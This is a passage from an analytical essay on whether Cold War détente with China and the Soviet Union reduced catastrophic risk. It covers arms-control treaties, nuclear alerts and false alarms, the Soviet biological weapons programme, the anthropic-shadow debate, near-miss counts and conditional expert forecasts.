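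That last phrase gave Beijing a reason to keep the area calm. But neither government gave up its position on Taiwan. They put the question aside, which was easier because Mao was in no hurry. In November 1973 he told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's chief foreign policy adviser, that China could do without Taiwan for the time being and "let it come after one hundred years".

The two governments also said they would oppose any country that sought "hegemony" in the Asia-Pacific region. They chiefly meant the Soviet Union. In the same text, they said that neither would make agreements directed at other states. Yet during the visit Kissinger gave a Chinese marshal a detailed briefing on Soviet forces near China's border.

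### Which dangers fell with China, and which rose

Détente made war between the United States and China much less likely, though the fighting between them had stopped before Nixon's 1972 visit. The historian Chen Jian found that about 320,000 Chinese troops served in North Vietnam between 1965 and 1969. Some of them shot at American aircraft, but China had withdrawn the troops by the middle of 1970.

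In 1963 and 1964, American officials had discussed attacking China's nuclear programme. The two governments opened liaison offices in 1973, and in 1979 they opened embassies and signed their science agreement. In 1974 the United States removed the nuclear weapons it had kept on Taiwan for 16 years, and its last troops left the island in 1979. After the United States lost its listening posts in Iran because of the revolution there, China agreed to host equipment for monitoring Soviet missile tests.

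But better relations with Washington did not make China peaceful towards its neighbours. In February 1979, about seven weeks after the United States and China established diplomatic relations, China invaded Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Deng Xiaoping had told President Jimmy Carter about the plan, and Carter had advised against it. Tens of thousands of soldiers died in a month. The Soviet Union did not enter the war, and Deng's new ties with Washington had probably made him more confident that it would stay out.

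The opening also frightened Taiwan's government, which could no longer count on American protection. Taiwan had been working secretly towards nuclear weapons since China's first test in 1964, and losing its ally gave it another reason to continue. Washington made it stop in 1977, and again in 1988 after a senior Taiwanese nuclear engineer and CIA informant left the country.

US relations with Moscow improved at first, because Soviet leaders didn't want to be left out. They agreed to a summit soon after Kissinger's secret trip to Beijing became public in July 1971. But by 1980, Washington was willing to sell China military equipment that it wouldn't sell to the Soviet Union, which gave Soviet leaders another reason to feel surrounded.

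China's nuclear programme continued much as before. It tested weapons in the atmosphere until October 1980. A table by the arms researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, reprinted in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, shows China's arsenal growing from 130 warheads in 1972 to 280 in 1980. Those figures are rough. The same table halves the arsenal between 2005 and 2006 because the researchers had new information, not because China had destroyed warheads.

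China later joined the main arms-control treaties, though it is hard to say how much détente contributed. The opening helped Beijing take China's seat at the United Nations in October 1971, and contact with other governments probably made it less suspicious that the treaties were designed to serve the superpowers. But China joined the Biological Weapons Convention only in 1984, and American officials have never been satisfied that it fully ended the programme they say it had. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, when relations with Washington were worse than for most of the 1980s, after Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 and the United States imposed sanctions.

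### The Taiwan crisis of 1995–96

The arrangement over Taiwan depended on nobody trying to force a decision about the island's status. In 1972 it was roughly true that the governments in Beijing and Taipei both claimed to rule one China, because Taiwan was a dictatorship led by men who had lost the Chinese civil war. By the 1990s Taiwan was becoming a democracy, and many of its people did not think of themselves as Chinese at all.

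In June 1995 Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, gave a speech at Cornell University, his alma mater. The Clinton administration had told Beijing it would not give him a visa, then changed its mind after Congress voted almost unanimously for the visit. China fired missiles into the sea north of Taiwan that summer. In March 1996, just before Taiwan's first direct presidential election, it fired more, and some landed close to the island's two main ports. Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area.

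Nobody died in combat, and Lee won the election easily. The crisis was much less dangerous than the one in 1958, when Chinese guns shelled islands held by Taiwan and American commanders planned for nuclear strikes. In 1996 a senior Chinese official was in Washington as the missiles fell, and the American defence secretary could warn him over dinner. That is some evidence that détente made a quarrel over Taiwan safer, but détente had not made a quarrel much less likely. The arrival of the American carriers also convinced Chinese leaders that they needed a navy and missiles that could keep the Americans away next time.

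### Whether engagement built a stronger rival

Critics of American policy since 1972 say that *engagement*, the policy of trading with China and drawing it into international institutions, calmed relations for a few decades but created a much more dangerous rival. The political scientist John Mearsheimer wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021 that engagement may have been "the worst strategic blunder any country has made in recent history". At market exchange rates, China's economy grew from about 6% of the size of America's in 1978 to about three-quarters in 2021.

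The charge fits the 1990s and 2000s much better than the 1970s. Trade between the two countries was only a little over $2 billion in 1979. Nixon and Carter wanted a partner against Moscow, so they needed China to be strong enough to worry the Soviet Union.

Defenders of engagement reply that China's growth came mainly from changes inside the country, such as letting farmers sell their own crops and allowing private firms. Much of the early foreign investment came from Hong Kong and Taiwan. Washington could have slowed the growth by keeping Chinese goods out, but Europe and Japan would have kept trading with China. Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard has also argued that American officials mostly hoped to change how China behaved abroad rather than make it a democracy, and that they partly succeeded.

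Poverty and isolation hadn't made China harmless either. In the 1960s it built a hydrogen bomb, sent troops to North Vietnam and fought the Soviet Union. If Washington had kept China out of world trade, China might now have fewer AI researchers, but it might also have less to lose from a war.

Daly (2022), in *China and the United States*, made a different argument for engagement. He expected forty years of contact to put "a floor under mutual hostility" unless there was a military conflict, because Chinese and American people had come to know and like each other too well to hate each other. But he also reported that in 2021, 76% of Americans had a negative opinion of China, and at least 62% of Chinese people felt the same about the United States. He said he could find no part of the relationship that worked well enough to be a model for the rest.

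If engagement halved both enmity and the American lead, the risk in the basic race model would be the same as before. The critics' best point is that much of the goodwill has gone, while China's factories and laboratories are still there. A calm period can therefore lower the risk while it lasts and raise it afterwards. This doesn't show that engagement was a mistake overall, since nobody knows how a hostile China would have developed instead.

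### Rules for ships at sea

Détente with Moscow produced more agreements, and their results are easier to trace. The most modest of them was also one of the most successful. In the 1960s Soviet and American ships and aircraft played chicken, harassed each other's fleets, aimed weapons at each other, and sometimes collided.

The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it barred crews from simulating attacks on the other side's ships, lighting up their bridges or dropping objects near them. Each navy had to give a few days' notice of dangerous exercises. Complaints went through naval attachés instead of politicians, and delegations met every year to review what had gone wrong.

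The first of these meetings, in May 1973, began with an airline losing the Soviet delegation's luggage. According to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), the Soviet admiral demanded to know where it was, and his American counterpart, for reasons he never understood, falsely replied that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. The Soviet admiral spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest the American was.

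Winkler, a naval historian, found that incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first ten years. Crews might have behaved better anyway in calmer times, but there is also evidence of how the agreement worked. In the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022), John Lehman, the US navy secretary in 1983, describes raising particular kinds of Soviet harassment at the annual meetings, after which "those practices stopped". In return, the Americans changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

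The agreement also outlasted détente. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and Soviet ships then interfered with American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreck. The Americans complained under the agreement, and the interference stopped. One American delegate thought the Soviet navy protected the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy raised its standing at home.

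The Incidents at Sea agreement did not limit the number of ships or what they carried, and it left out encounters between submarines. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* says that Washington insisted on leaving these out, presumably because it didn't want rules about how close American submarines could get to the Soviet ones they spied on. In November 1974 a Soviet attack submarine collided with an American submarine built to carry nuclear missiles. A newspaper column from the following months, quoted by Old Salt Blog, said they had come within inches of sinking each other. CIA files released in 2017 confirmed the collision.

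### Limits on missiles but not on warheads

In the same week of May 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One of them, the Interim Agreement, was to last five years. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as a holding action to give negotiators time. The agreement stopped both countries from building new silos for intercontinental missiles, which left the United States with 1,054 and the Soviet Union with 1,618.

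Each country could still add missiles on submarines if it scrapped older missiles to make room. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the ceilings as 710 launch tubes for the United States, which had 656, and 950 for the Soviet Union, which had 740. The agreement did not cover bombers or limit how many warheads a missile could carry.

That omission mattered because engineers had just worked out how to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target, using *multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles*, or MIRVs. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, record that the United States put its first MIRVed missiles on alert in August 1970. By July 1975 its Minuteman force had 450 missiles with one warhead and 550 with up to three. It still had 1,000 missiles, but they could now carry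 2,100 warheads.

American officials knew this when they signed. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), apparently a set of American talking points, presents the coming increase in Minuteman warheads as a reason to be pleased with the deal. The historian John Maurer has described Nixon's approach as "competitive arms control," which meant limiting the Soviet Union in numbers of weapons, where it was gaining, while racing ahead in technology. The notes also concede that the Soviets may not have intended to build more missiles anyway.

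MIRVs made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fired everything would destroy only 500 silos and have no missiles left. With three warheads per missile, it could destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. Submarines would have survived to retaliate, so a first strike remained a terrible idea. But in a crisis each government had more reason to fear that it would lose its land-based missiles if it waited.

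Kissinger said in late 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully. By then the Soviet Union was about to deploy its own MIRVs, which are multiple warheads on one missile that can each be aimed at a different target. Its SS-18 missile could carry eight warheads in an early version and ten in a later one.

**Missile defence.** The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country only 200 interceptors against long-range missiles, and a later change cut this to 100. The treaty stopped a security dilemma over interceptors early. It did not restrict defences against aircraft or short-range missiles, or most research.

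Of the agreements signed in 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty probably did the most to hold back the arms race, though other factors helped. Missile defence worked badly and Congress was turning against it. In *The Double Game*, the historian James Cameron argues that these problems pushed Nixon into accepting limits he hadn't wanted. The United States closed its only site in 1976, within months of finishing it. But it kept deploying MIRVs, which it had justified partly as a way to overwhelm the Soviet defences that the treaty had since ruled out.

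**Later agreements.** In 1974 the two governments agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. That November, at Vladivostok, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev settled the outline of a second SALT treaty. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, it would allow each side 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs. With even five warheads each, those 1,320 would carry 6,600, so the ceiling left plenty of room for the arsenals to grow.

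Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in June 1979. The Senate never voted on it, but both countries mostly kept to it for several years. In 1985, well into the next period of hostility, the US Navy took the missile submarine *Sam Rayburn* out of service to stay under the MIRV ceiling.

### Arsenals in the 1970s

The table uses the official American totals in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) and the Soviet estimates that CNDP reprinted. The last column, from Norris and Cochran, counts only Soviet strategic warheads, the ones on long-range missiles and bombers.

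| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Combined | Soviet strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 26,516 | 14,478 | 40,994 | 2,550 |
| 1973 | 27,835 | 15,915 | 43,750 | 2,681 |
| 1974 | 28,537 | 17,385 | 45,922 | 2,843 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,055 | 46,574 | 3,565 |
| 1976 | 25,914 | 21,205 | 47,119 | 4,005 |
| 1977 | 25,542 | 23,044 | 48,586 | 4,518 |
| 1978 | 24,418 | 25,393 | 49,811 | 5,517 |
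| 1979 | 24,138 | 27,935 | 52,073 | 6,700 |
| 1980 | 24,104 | 30,062 | 54,166 | 7,488 |

The combined total rose by about a third. The American stockpile shrank a little, but it had been shrinking since 1967, mostly because the armed forces were retiring old short-range weapons. Soviet warheads more than doubled. The last column, which shows the effect of MIRVs, hardly grew until 1974 and then rose by more than 4,600 in six years.

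The Soviet nuclear stockpile appears to have grown faster after 1972, despite détente. It grew by about 1,150 warheads a year in the eight years before 1972, about 1,950 a year in the next eight, and about 2,500 a year from 1980 to 1986, when the world total peaked at more than 70,000. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, warn that secrecy makes such totals uncertain. The smooth rise may partly reflect how analysts made their estimates, but nothing suggests that Soviet production slowed.

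Without SALT, warhead totals might have risen even faster, since the Soviet Union could have built more silos and filled them with MIRVed missiles. The extra warheads may also have added less danger than the totals suggest, because in 1972 the two countries already had nine times the roughly 4,400 warheads that Xia and colleagues assumed in their worst famine estimate. The growing temptation to fire first was probably a bigger problem than the extra warheads.

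### The nuclear alert of October 1973

On 22 June 1973, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War*, in which they promised to avoid threats or force that could endanger peace. They also agreed that their governments would "immediately enter into urgent consultations" if a risk of nuclear conflict arose anywhere. The agreement did not limit weapons, set penalties or change either country's duties to its allies. Kissinger, who negotiated it, later wrote that it had achieved little.

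The test came four months later, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October and the superpowers flew weapons to opposite sides. Kissinger went to Moscow and arranged a ceasefire, which began on 22 October. But documents in *Kissinger Gave Green Light for Israeli Offensive Violating 1973 Cease-Fire* (2003), from the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that gets secret records released, show that he had secretly let Israeli leaders know they could keep advancing for a while. Israeli forces surrounded Egypt's Third Army, and Brezhnev complained over the hotline.

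On the evening of 24 October, Brezhnev wrote to Nixon proposing that they send troops together to enforce the ceasefire, and warned that Moscow might have to act alone if Washington refused. Nixon was in bed, with the Watergate scandal at its height. Kissinger and a few senior officials put American forces around the world on Defcon 3, the highest level of readiness since the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 strategic forces had gone to Defcon 2, which the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* describes as one step short of a general war posture.

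American officials had some reason for alarm. According to CIA briefings released decades later and reported by JTA, a Jewish news agency, a Soviet ship appeared to be taking nuclear weapons to Egypt. Nobody has publicly confirmed that it was. The Soviet navy had also built up a squadron of more than 90 vessels in the Mediterranean, close to the American fleet.

Soviet leaders don't seem to have planned to fight. The article summarised in Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon* uses newer evidence to argue that Soviet behaviour was "simply a case of bad crisis management". Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who took notes at the leaders' meetings, later wrote that the American alert baffled them and they decided to ignore it. Egypt dropped its request for superpower troops, and the crisis passed within days.

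The June agreement did not work as written. Washington went on alert several hours before replying to Brezhnev, and its reply quoted the agreement to warn him that sending Soviet troops would violate it. Good personal relations may still have helped. Brezhnev had invested a great deal in détente and had reason not to answer one alert with another. But nuclear crises still happened during détente, and this was the most serious one between 1962 and the end of the Cold War in which American leaders deliberately raised the alert worldwide.

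### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The worst failure of the détente years involved biological weapons and stayed secret for more than a decade. Nixon had ended America's biological weapons programme in 1969. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, making or storing such weapons. The treaty has no inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

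Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet leaders created Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that looked like a civilian drug business. It worked alongside the military's programme on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and later on making microbes resistant to antibiotics. In their history of the Soviet programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe it as the largest and most sophisticated the world has known. By the late 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

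An accident nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, left for the West in 1992 and said that the military had kept about 20 tonnes of smallpox ready for use. Other specialists have questioned some of Alibek's claims, but not the existence of the programme.

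Détente did not cause the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was older than the treaty. Rivalry was part of the motive, since Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. But the treaty may have made the programme easier to hide, because Western governments thought the matter was settled and watched less closely. The arsenal grew fastest in years when the two leaders were on friendly terms, and for anyone worried about human extinction, an arsenal of contagious diseases is at least as alarming as more warheads.

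### The end of détente and the false alarms

Americans and Soviets had never agreed on what détente meant. Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat at the SALT talks and later the leading historian of those talks, argued that Washington expected Moscow to stop helping revolutions abroad, while Moscow thought it had won the right to behave as America's equal. Soviet aircraft carried Cuban troops and weapons to Angola and Ethiopia. Congress tied trade with the Soviet Union to Jewish emigration from there. Moscow deployed a new missile, the SS-20, aimed at Western Europe, and in December 1979 NATO decided to deploy its own missiles in response. Two weeks later the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to put SALT II aside.

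The false alarms that followed are among the most frightening near misses on record, but hostility didn't cause the faults behind them:

- On 9 November 1979, while SALT II was still before the Senate, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Somebody had fed an exercise scenario into the live system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed nothing, and called it off within minutes.
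- On 3 June 1980 the screens showed missiles again, with numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. The cause was a faulty computer chip that cost 46 cents, and it happened again three days later.
- On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. It had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and reported a malfunction.

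The earliest of these false alarms came before the invasion of Afghanistan, so we can learn little about the effects of détente by counting them. The danger from a false alarm is roughly the chance that it happens multiplied by the chance that leaders believe it and act. Relations matter more for the second chance. They don't affect how often a chip fails, but an officer who thinks the enemy is planning an attack is more likely to believe a warning. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down the Korean airliner, when Soviet commanders were expecting the worst. War did not depend on him alone, because other officers and ground radars would have had to confirm his report before anyone launched.

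### How dangerous was Able Archer?

Soviet fear of an attack had been building since 1981. The National Security Archive's *Soviet Side 1983 War Scare* (2018) includes a 1981 speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main task was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Soviet spies in Western capitals began reporting details such as lights left on in ministries and changes in blood donation. By November 1983, Andropov was leading the country and dying of kidney disease, and NATO was about to deploy missiles that could hit Soviet territory within minutes.

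That month NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which headquarters staff practised the steps for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Germany, noticed and advised against raising NATO's alert in response. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" without knowing it.

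Historians disagree about how close Able Archer came to causing a war. Documents the archive published show that senior people in Soviet intelligence, the military and the leadership feared, to varying degrees, that NATO might use its autumn exercises as cover for an attack. Nate Jones, who spent years getting American records released, thinks the danger was real. Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using Eastern European archives, that Soviet leaders knew Able Archer was an exercise and weren't close to attacking. Vojtech Mastny points out that Warsaw Pact spies had penetrated NATO well enough to know its plans. A CIA-led estimate in 1984 also concluded that Soviet leaders did not think war was imminent.

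Some of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. Soviet officials could fear that America would attack some day, and order their spies to look for signs of it, without believing that an attack was imminent. There is good evidence for this general fear, but little evidence that anyone in Moscow considered firing first in November 1983. Most of it comes from a KGB defector, Oleg Gordievsky, and from alerts that commanders might have ordered as a routine precaution. Many of the Soviet military's records are still closed.

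The scare seems to have changed Ronald Reagan's mind. He had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983, and he later wrote that he was surprised how many Soviet officials feared an American attack. In January 1984 he gave a much more conciliatory speech.

### Before, during and after détente

The warhead totals in this table are for the end of each period. Some of the changes, such as the growth in Soviet warheads, began before 1972.

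| Indicator | Before (1962–71) | During (1972–79) | After (1980–85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest known US nuclear alert | Defcon 2 (1962) | Defcon 3 (1973) | No worldwide alert |
| US and Soviet warheads | 38,922 | 52,073 | 62,565 |
| Soviet strategic warheads | 2,469 | 6,700 | 9,997 |
| Limits on long-range missiles | None | SALT I | SALT II, unratified but mostly kept |
| US-Soviet incidents at sea | Frequent | Far fewer | Still far fewer |
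| Well-known false alarms | 1967, when a solar storm disrupted radars | November 1979 | June 1980, September 1983 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Secret military programme | Much larger, despite the ban | Still growing |
| US-China relations | No embassies | Liaison offices, then embassies | Embassies and some military sales |
| US nuclear weapons on Taiwan | Yes | Removed in 1974 | None |
| Dispute over Taiwan | Unsettled | Set aside | Set aside |

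## How far history and forecasts can test the claim

No nuclear war broke out before, during or after détente, so counting wars can't show which period was safest. The peace of the 1970s is very weak evidence that détente worked, because it would probably have lasted anyway.

Suppose the chance of nuclear war was 1% a year without détente, and détente halved it to 0.5%. The chance of getting through the eight years from 1972 to 1979 without a war would be:

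- 0.995 to the power of 8, or 96.1%, if détente halved the risk
- 0.99 to the power of 8, or 92.3%, if it made no difference

Dividing 96.1% by 92.3% gives a *likelihood ratio* of about 1.04, which means that eight years of peace are about 1.04 times as probable if détente halved the risk as if it did nothing. A ratio of 1 favours neither explanation, and a ratio of 10 is fairly strong evidence. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely would move only from 50% to 51% confidence that détente halved the risk.

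At these rates, peace would have to last about 457 years for the ratio to reach 10 in favour of the view that détente halved the risk. Even a nuclear war during those eight years would have favoured the sceptics by a ratio of only about two, because the chance of one was 7.7% if détente did nothing and 3.9% if it halved the risk.

Peace during détente is stronger evidence that détente reduced the risk of war if that risk was high to begin with. If détente cut the yearly risk from 10% to 5%, eight years of peace would be 1.54 times as likely as if the risk had stayed at 10%. But *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* forecast a 0.35% chance of a full-scale nuclear war starting in 2022, and estimated a similar yearly risk during the Cold War. Halving a risk that small would make eight years of peace only about 1.01 times as likely.

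### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Arsenals and incidents at sea are more informative than the absence of war, but comparing them before and after 1972 still can't separate the effect of better relations from other causes.

One reason is that scares can cause détente. The hotline and the test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Governments often make peace just after danger peaks, when it would probably have fallen anyway. Comparing October 1962 with October 1963 would make the hotline look very effective, although it wasn't put to important use until 1967.

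If fear leads to cooperation, a frightening event could make the following years safer. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how an accidental nuclear explosion would change their forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe. About 15% said they would lower their forecasts, because the shock might push governments to act.

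Technology and the military balance were changing at the same time as US-Soviet relations. The United States began launching a new kind of missile-warning satellite in 1970, and in November 1979 officers used satellites to confirm that a reported Soviet attack wasn't real. They could have done so without détente. Missiles with several warheads made the 1970s more dangerous, but engineers had developed them before Nixon went to Moscow. A simple comparison would wrongly attribute the effects of both technologies to détente.

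There are also very few cases to compare. Nixon eased relations with Beijing and Moscow within a few months of each other, and Soviet leaders agreed to a summit partly because he was going to China, so these are hardly two independent tests. The eight years of détente don't count as eight tests either, because most of the same weapons and many of the same leaders carried over from one year to the next.

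### The anthropic shadow

Historians can study only a past that people survived, because a crisis that killed everyone in the 1960s would have left nobody to count it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes the past look safer than it was.

Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption, which their people have a 10% chance of surviving. About 500 planets have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of them. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or 9%, have had an eruption. Survivors who took 9% to be the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

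The error grows as the disaster gets deadlier. If an eruption always killed everyone, nobody would be alive to find one in the record. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that, for events certain to cause extinction, we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history. They were writing mainly about natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts, but the same reasoning could apply to wars and weapons.

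The philosopher Teruji Thomas replied in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the survivors' own survival is also evidence. If deadly eruptions were common, a long history without a fatal one would be extremely unlikely, so such a history is a sign that the risk is low. Thomas showed that this evidence cancels out the bias.

Suppose the record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption, which people survived. That record is about 72 times more probable if the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11 than if it is 1 in 2. This ratio is the same however deadly eruptions are, because people had to survive exactly one eruption in either case.

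Thomas also imagined a Martian who has watched Earth throughout and would be alive whatever happened here. She could have seen humanity die out, so the anthropic shadow doesn't affect her, and she would judge the chance of eruptions from the record in the ordinary way. A human with the same record has no good reason to reach a different answer. Thomas expects disagreement from some philosophers who think the number of people who come to exist should affect such estimates.

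Thomas seems to have the better argument, but the dispute makes little difference to the evidence from détente. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, surviving those eight years is no evidence about the risk, and the likelihood ratio is 1 instead of 1.04. Survivorship bias is also weaker for nuclear war than for extinction, because billions of people would survive even in the worst famine estimates, and some of them would record what happened. The bias would be strongest for engineered pandemics and superintelligence, but there is almost no historical record of these to misread.

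### Counting near misses

Near misses are much more common than nuclear wars, so they might show a trend that wars can't. The best-known list comes from the London think tank Chatham House. Its report *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) describes 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002.

The study lists cases in which someone nearly used nuclear weapons because of a misjudgement or misunderstanding. It therefore excludes accidents with the weapons themselves. It also excludes the Berlin crisis of 1961, because the evidence suggested that both sides had escalated as a deliberate hedge. That choice is reasonable for a study of human error, but it makes the list less useful for studying rivalry, since hostility most obviously increases the danger of deliberate confrontation.

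The list can make détente look good or bad, depending on how one counts:

| Period | Incidents listed | Per year | Separate episodes | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962–71 | 4 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1972–79 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 1980–85 | 3 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.50 |

All four incidents in the 1960s happened during the Cuban missile crisis or within weeks of it. Détente looks like the safest of the three periods if these incidents are counted separately, but more dangerous than the decade before it if they are counted as one episode.

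The rise after 1979 could easily be chance. If the five incidents from 1972 to 1985 had been equally likely to happen in any year, there would be a 37% chance that three or more happened from 1980 to 1985.

Other counts differ. Chatham House's later list, Lewis and Aghlani's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016), has one fewer incident. The political scientist Andrew Bennett identified twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or might have considered it, and another thirteen in which a weapon nearly went off by accident or without authorisation.

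Secrecy is a bigger problem than definitions. Lewis and colleagues warned that their list might include only a small share of the incidents that have occurred. Britain and the United States release more records than other nuclear powers, which makes them look more accident-prone. The list has no Chinese incidents, and Lewis and colleagues stressed that this reflects how little anyone outside China knows.

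Secrecy also distorts the trend, because records often come out decades later. In May 1967 a solar storm disrupted American warning radars, and commanders at first suspected Soviet jamming. Researchers published a full account only in 2016, too late for the Chatham House list. That list includes no incidents between October 2002 and its publication in 2014, perhaps because those years were safer or because the files are still closed.

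An air force that investigates every false alarm will record more near misses than one that hides them, but will probably be safer. In June 1980, officers caught the faulty chip before anyone launched a missile, so the incident is evidence both that the warning system was unreliable and that the checks on it worked.

### Measuring hostility

Testing the claim also requires a measure of relations. Researchers at Tsinghua University score China's relations with other major powers for every month since 1950, on a scale from −9 to 9. They give each event a value, and a friendly gesture raises the score more when relations are bad than when they are good. The index covers Nixon's visit and the present rivalry on the same scale, which few other measures do.

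But the index relies heavily on official Chinese sources, so it may miss quarrels that Beijing preferred not to publicise. It also combines trade, Taiwan and military contact into a single score, though each premise of the claim depends on different parts of the relationship.

Coded event data can separate them. Software sorts news reports by who did what to whom, and scores each action from −10, for a military attack, to 10, for the most cooperative acts. The largest such dataset, GDELT, starts in 1979, just as détente was ending. An older one, the Conflict and Peace Data Bank, covers 1948 to 1978, but its researchers read newspapers and coded events by hand, so joining the two is difficult. The number of news reports has also grown enormously, so the number of hostile events would rise even if relations stayed the same. Researchers therefore need to look at the share of events that are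 hostile.

Public feeling and official relations can move in opposite directions. China Pulse's *Threat and Opportunity* (2026) found that Chinese people's feelings towards the United States fell from 37 to 34 out of 100 in the second half of 2025. Yet Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Surveying the Experts*, their study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that relations had stabilised somewhat after Trump and Xi made their agreements late in 2025. An analyst who used only one of these measures could therefore reach a different conclusion about whether the rivalry was getting worse than an analyst who used the other.

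None of these measures can usefully be compared with the number of catastrophes, which is zero. They could be compared with things that happen often and might lead to one:

- For war, how often Chinese and American aircraft have dangerous encounters, and how quickly each military answers the other's calls.
- For technology, how long AI companies test new models before releasing them, and how often officials cite China when they reject a safety rule.
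- For cooperation, how quickly each country shares virus samples, or tells the other about a serious AI incident.

A researcher could then check whether a fall in the Tsinghua score usually comes before a rise in dangerous encounters. The score would have to exclude those encounters, or the result would be partly true by definition. The index has more than 900 monthly values, but relations change slowly, so they may contain only a dozen or so turning points.

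### What forecasters say

Researchers can't observe a world with calmer US-China relations, but they can use *conditional forecasting*, in which people estimate the chance of a catastrophe if relations improve and the chance if they get worse. The difference between the two estimates shows how much those people think relations affect the risk.

The closest thing to a large study of this kind is by Williams and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked how various events would change the chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2045. Only 36 experts and 11 superforecasters gave usable answers to the questions about Taiwan and a US-China clash. The table shows the factor by which the median member of each group would multiply their original forecast.

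| If this happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan by 2030 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| The US and China suffer 500 military deaths fighting each other by 2030 | 1.8 | 2 |
| All nuclear-armed states join a secure crisis network | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Governments adopt that and five other safety policies | 0.5 | 0.58 |

The first row implies that catastrophe would be about four times as likely with an invasion as without one, a larger difference than the rise from 5% to 11.5% suggests. The median expert gave a 5% chance of catastrophe overall, which includes the possibility of an invasion, and a 25% chance of an invasion by 2030. If the chance of catastrophe is 11.5% with an invasion, it must be about 2.8% without one for the average to be 5%. This calculation is rough because the medians come from different people's answers.

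The study is good evidence that experts think a war over Taiwan would be very dangerous, which few people doubt. It provides much less evidence about hostility short of war. The median participant would not change their forecast after learning that hostile countries had held summits. The crisis network offers more support for the premise about cooperation, but the median expert gave it only a 15% chance of being set up.

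Williams and colleagues also warned that a conditional forecast doesn't measure cause and effect. Someone might lower their forecast after an arms control agreement because the agreement showed that relations had already improved, even if they thought the agreement itself was useless. Very few participants lived in East Asia, so the study may miss how Chinese experts see the danger.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has questions closer to the subject but far fewer answers. In November 2025, 575 forecasters on MetaculusOutlooks and TomL's *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (2021) put the chance of war at 15%. On a conditional version, will_aldred's *US-China war before 2035?* (2024), 22 forecasters put it at 5% if the United States threatened to use nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan, and 4.9% if it didn't.

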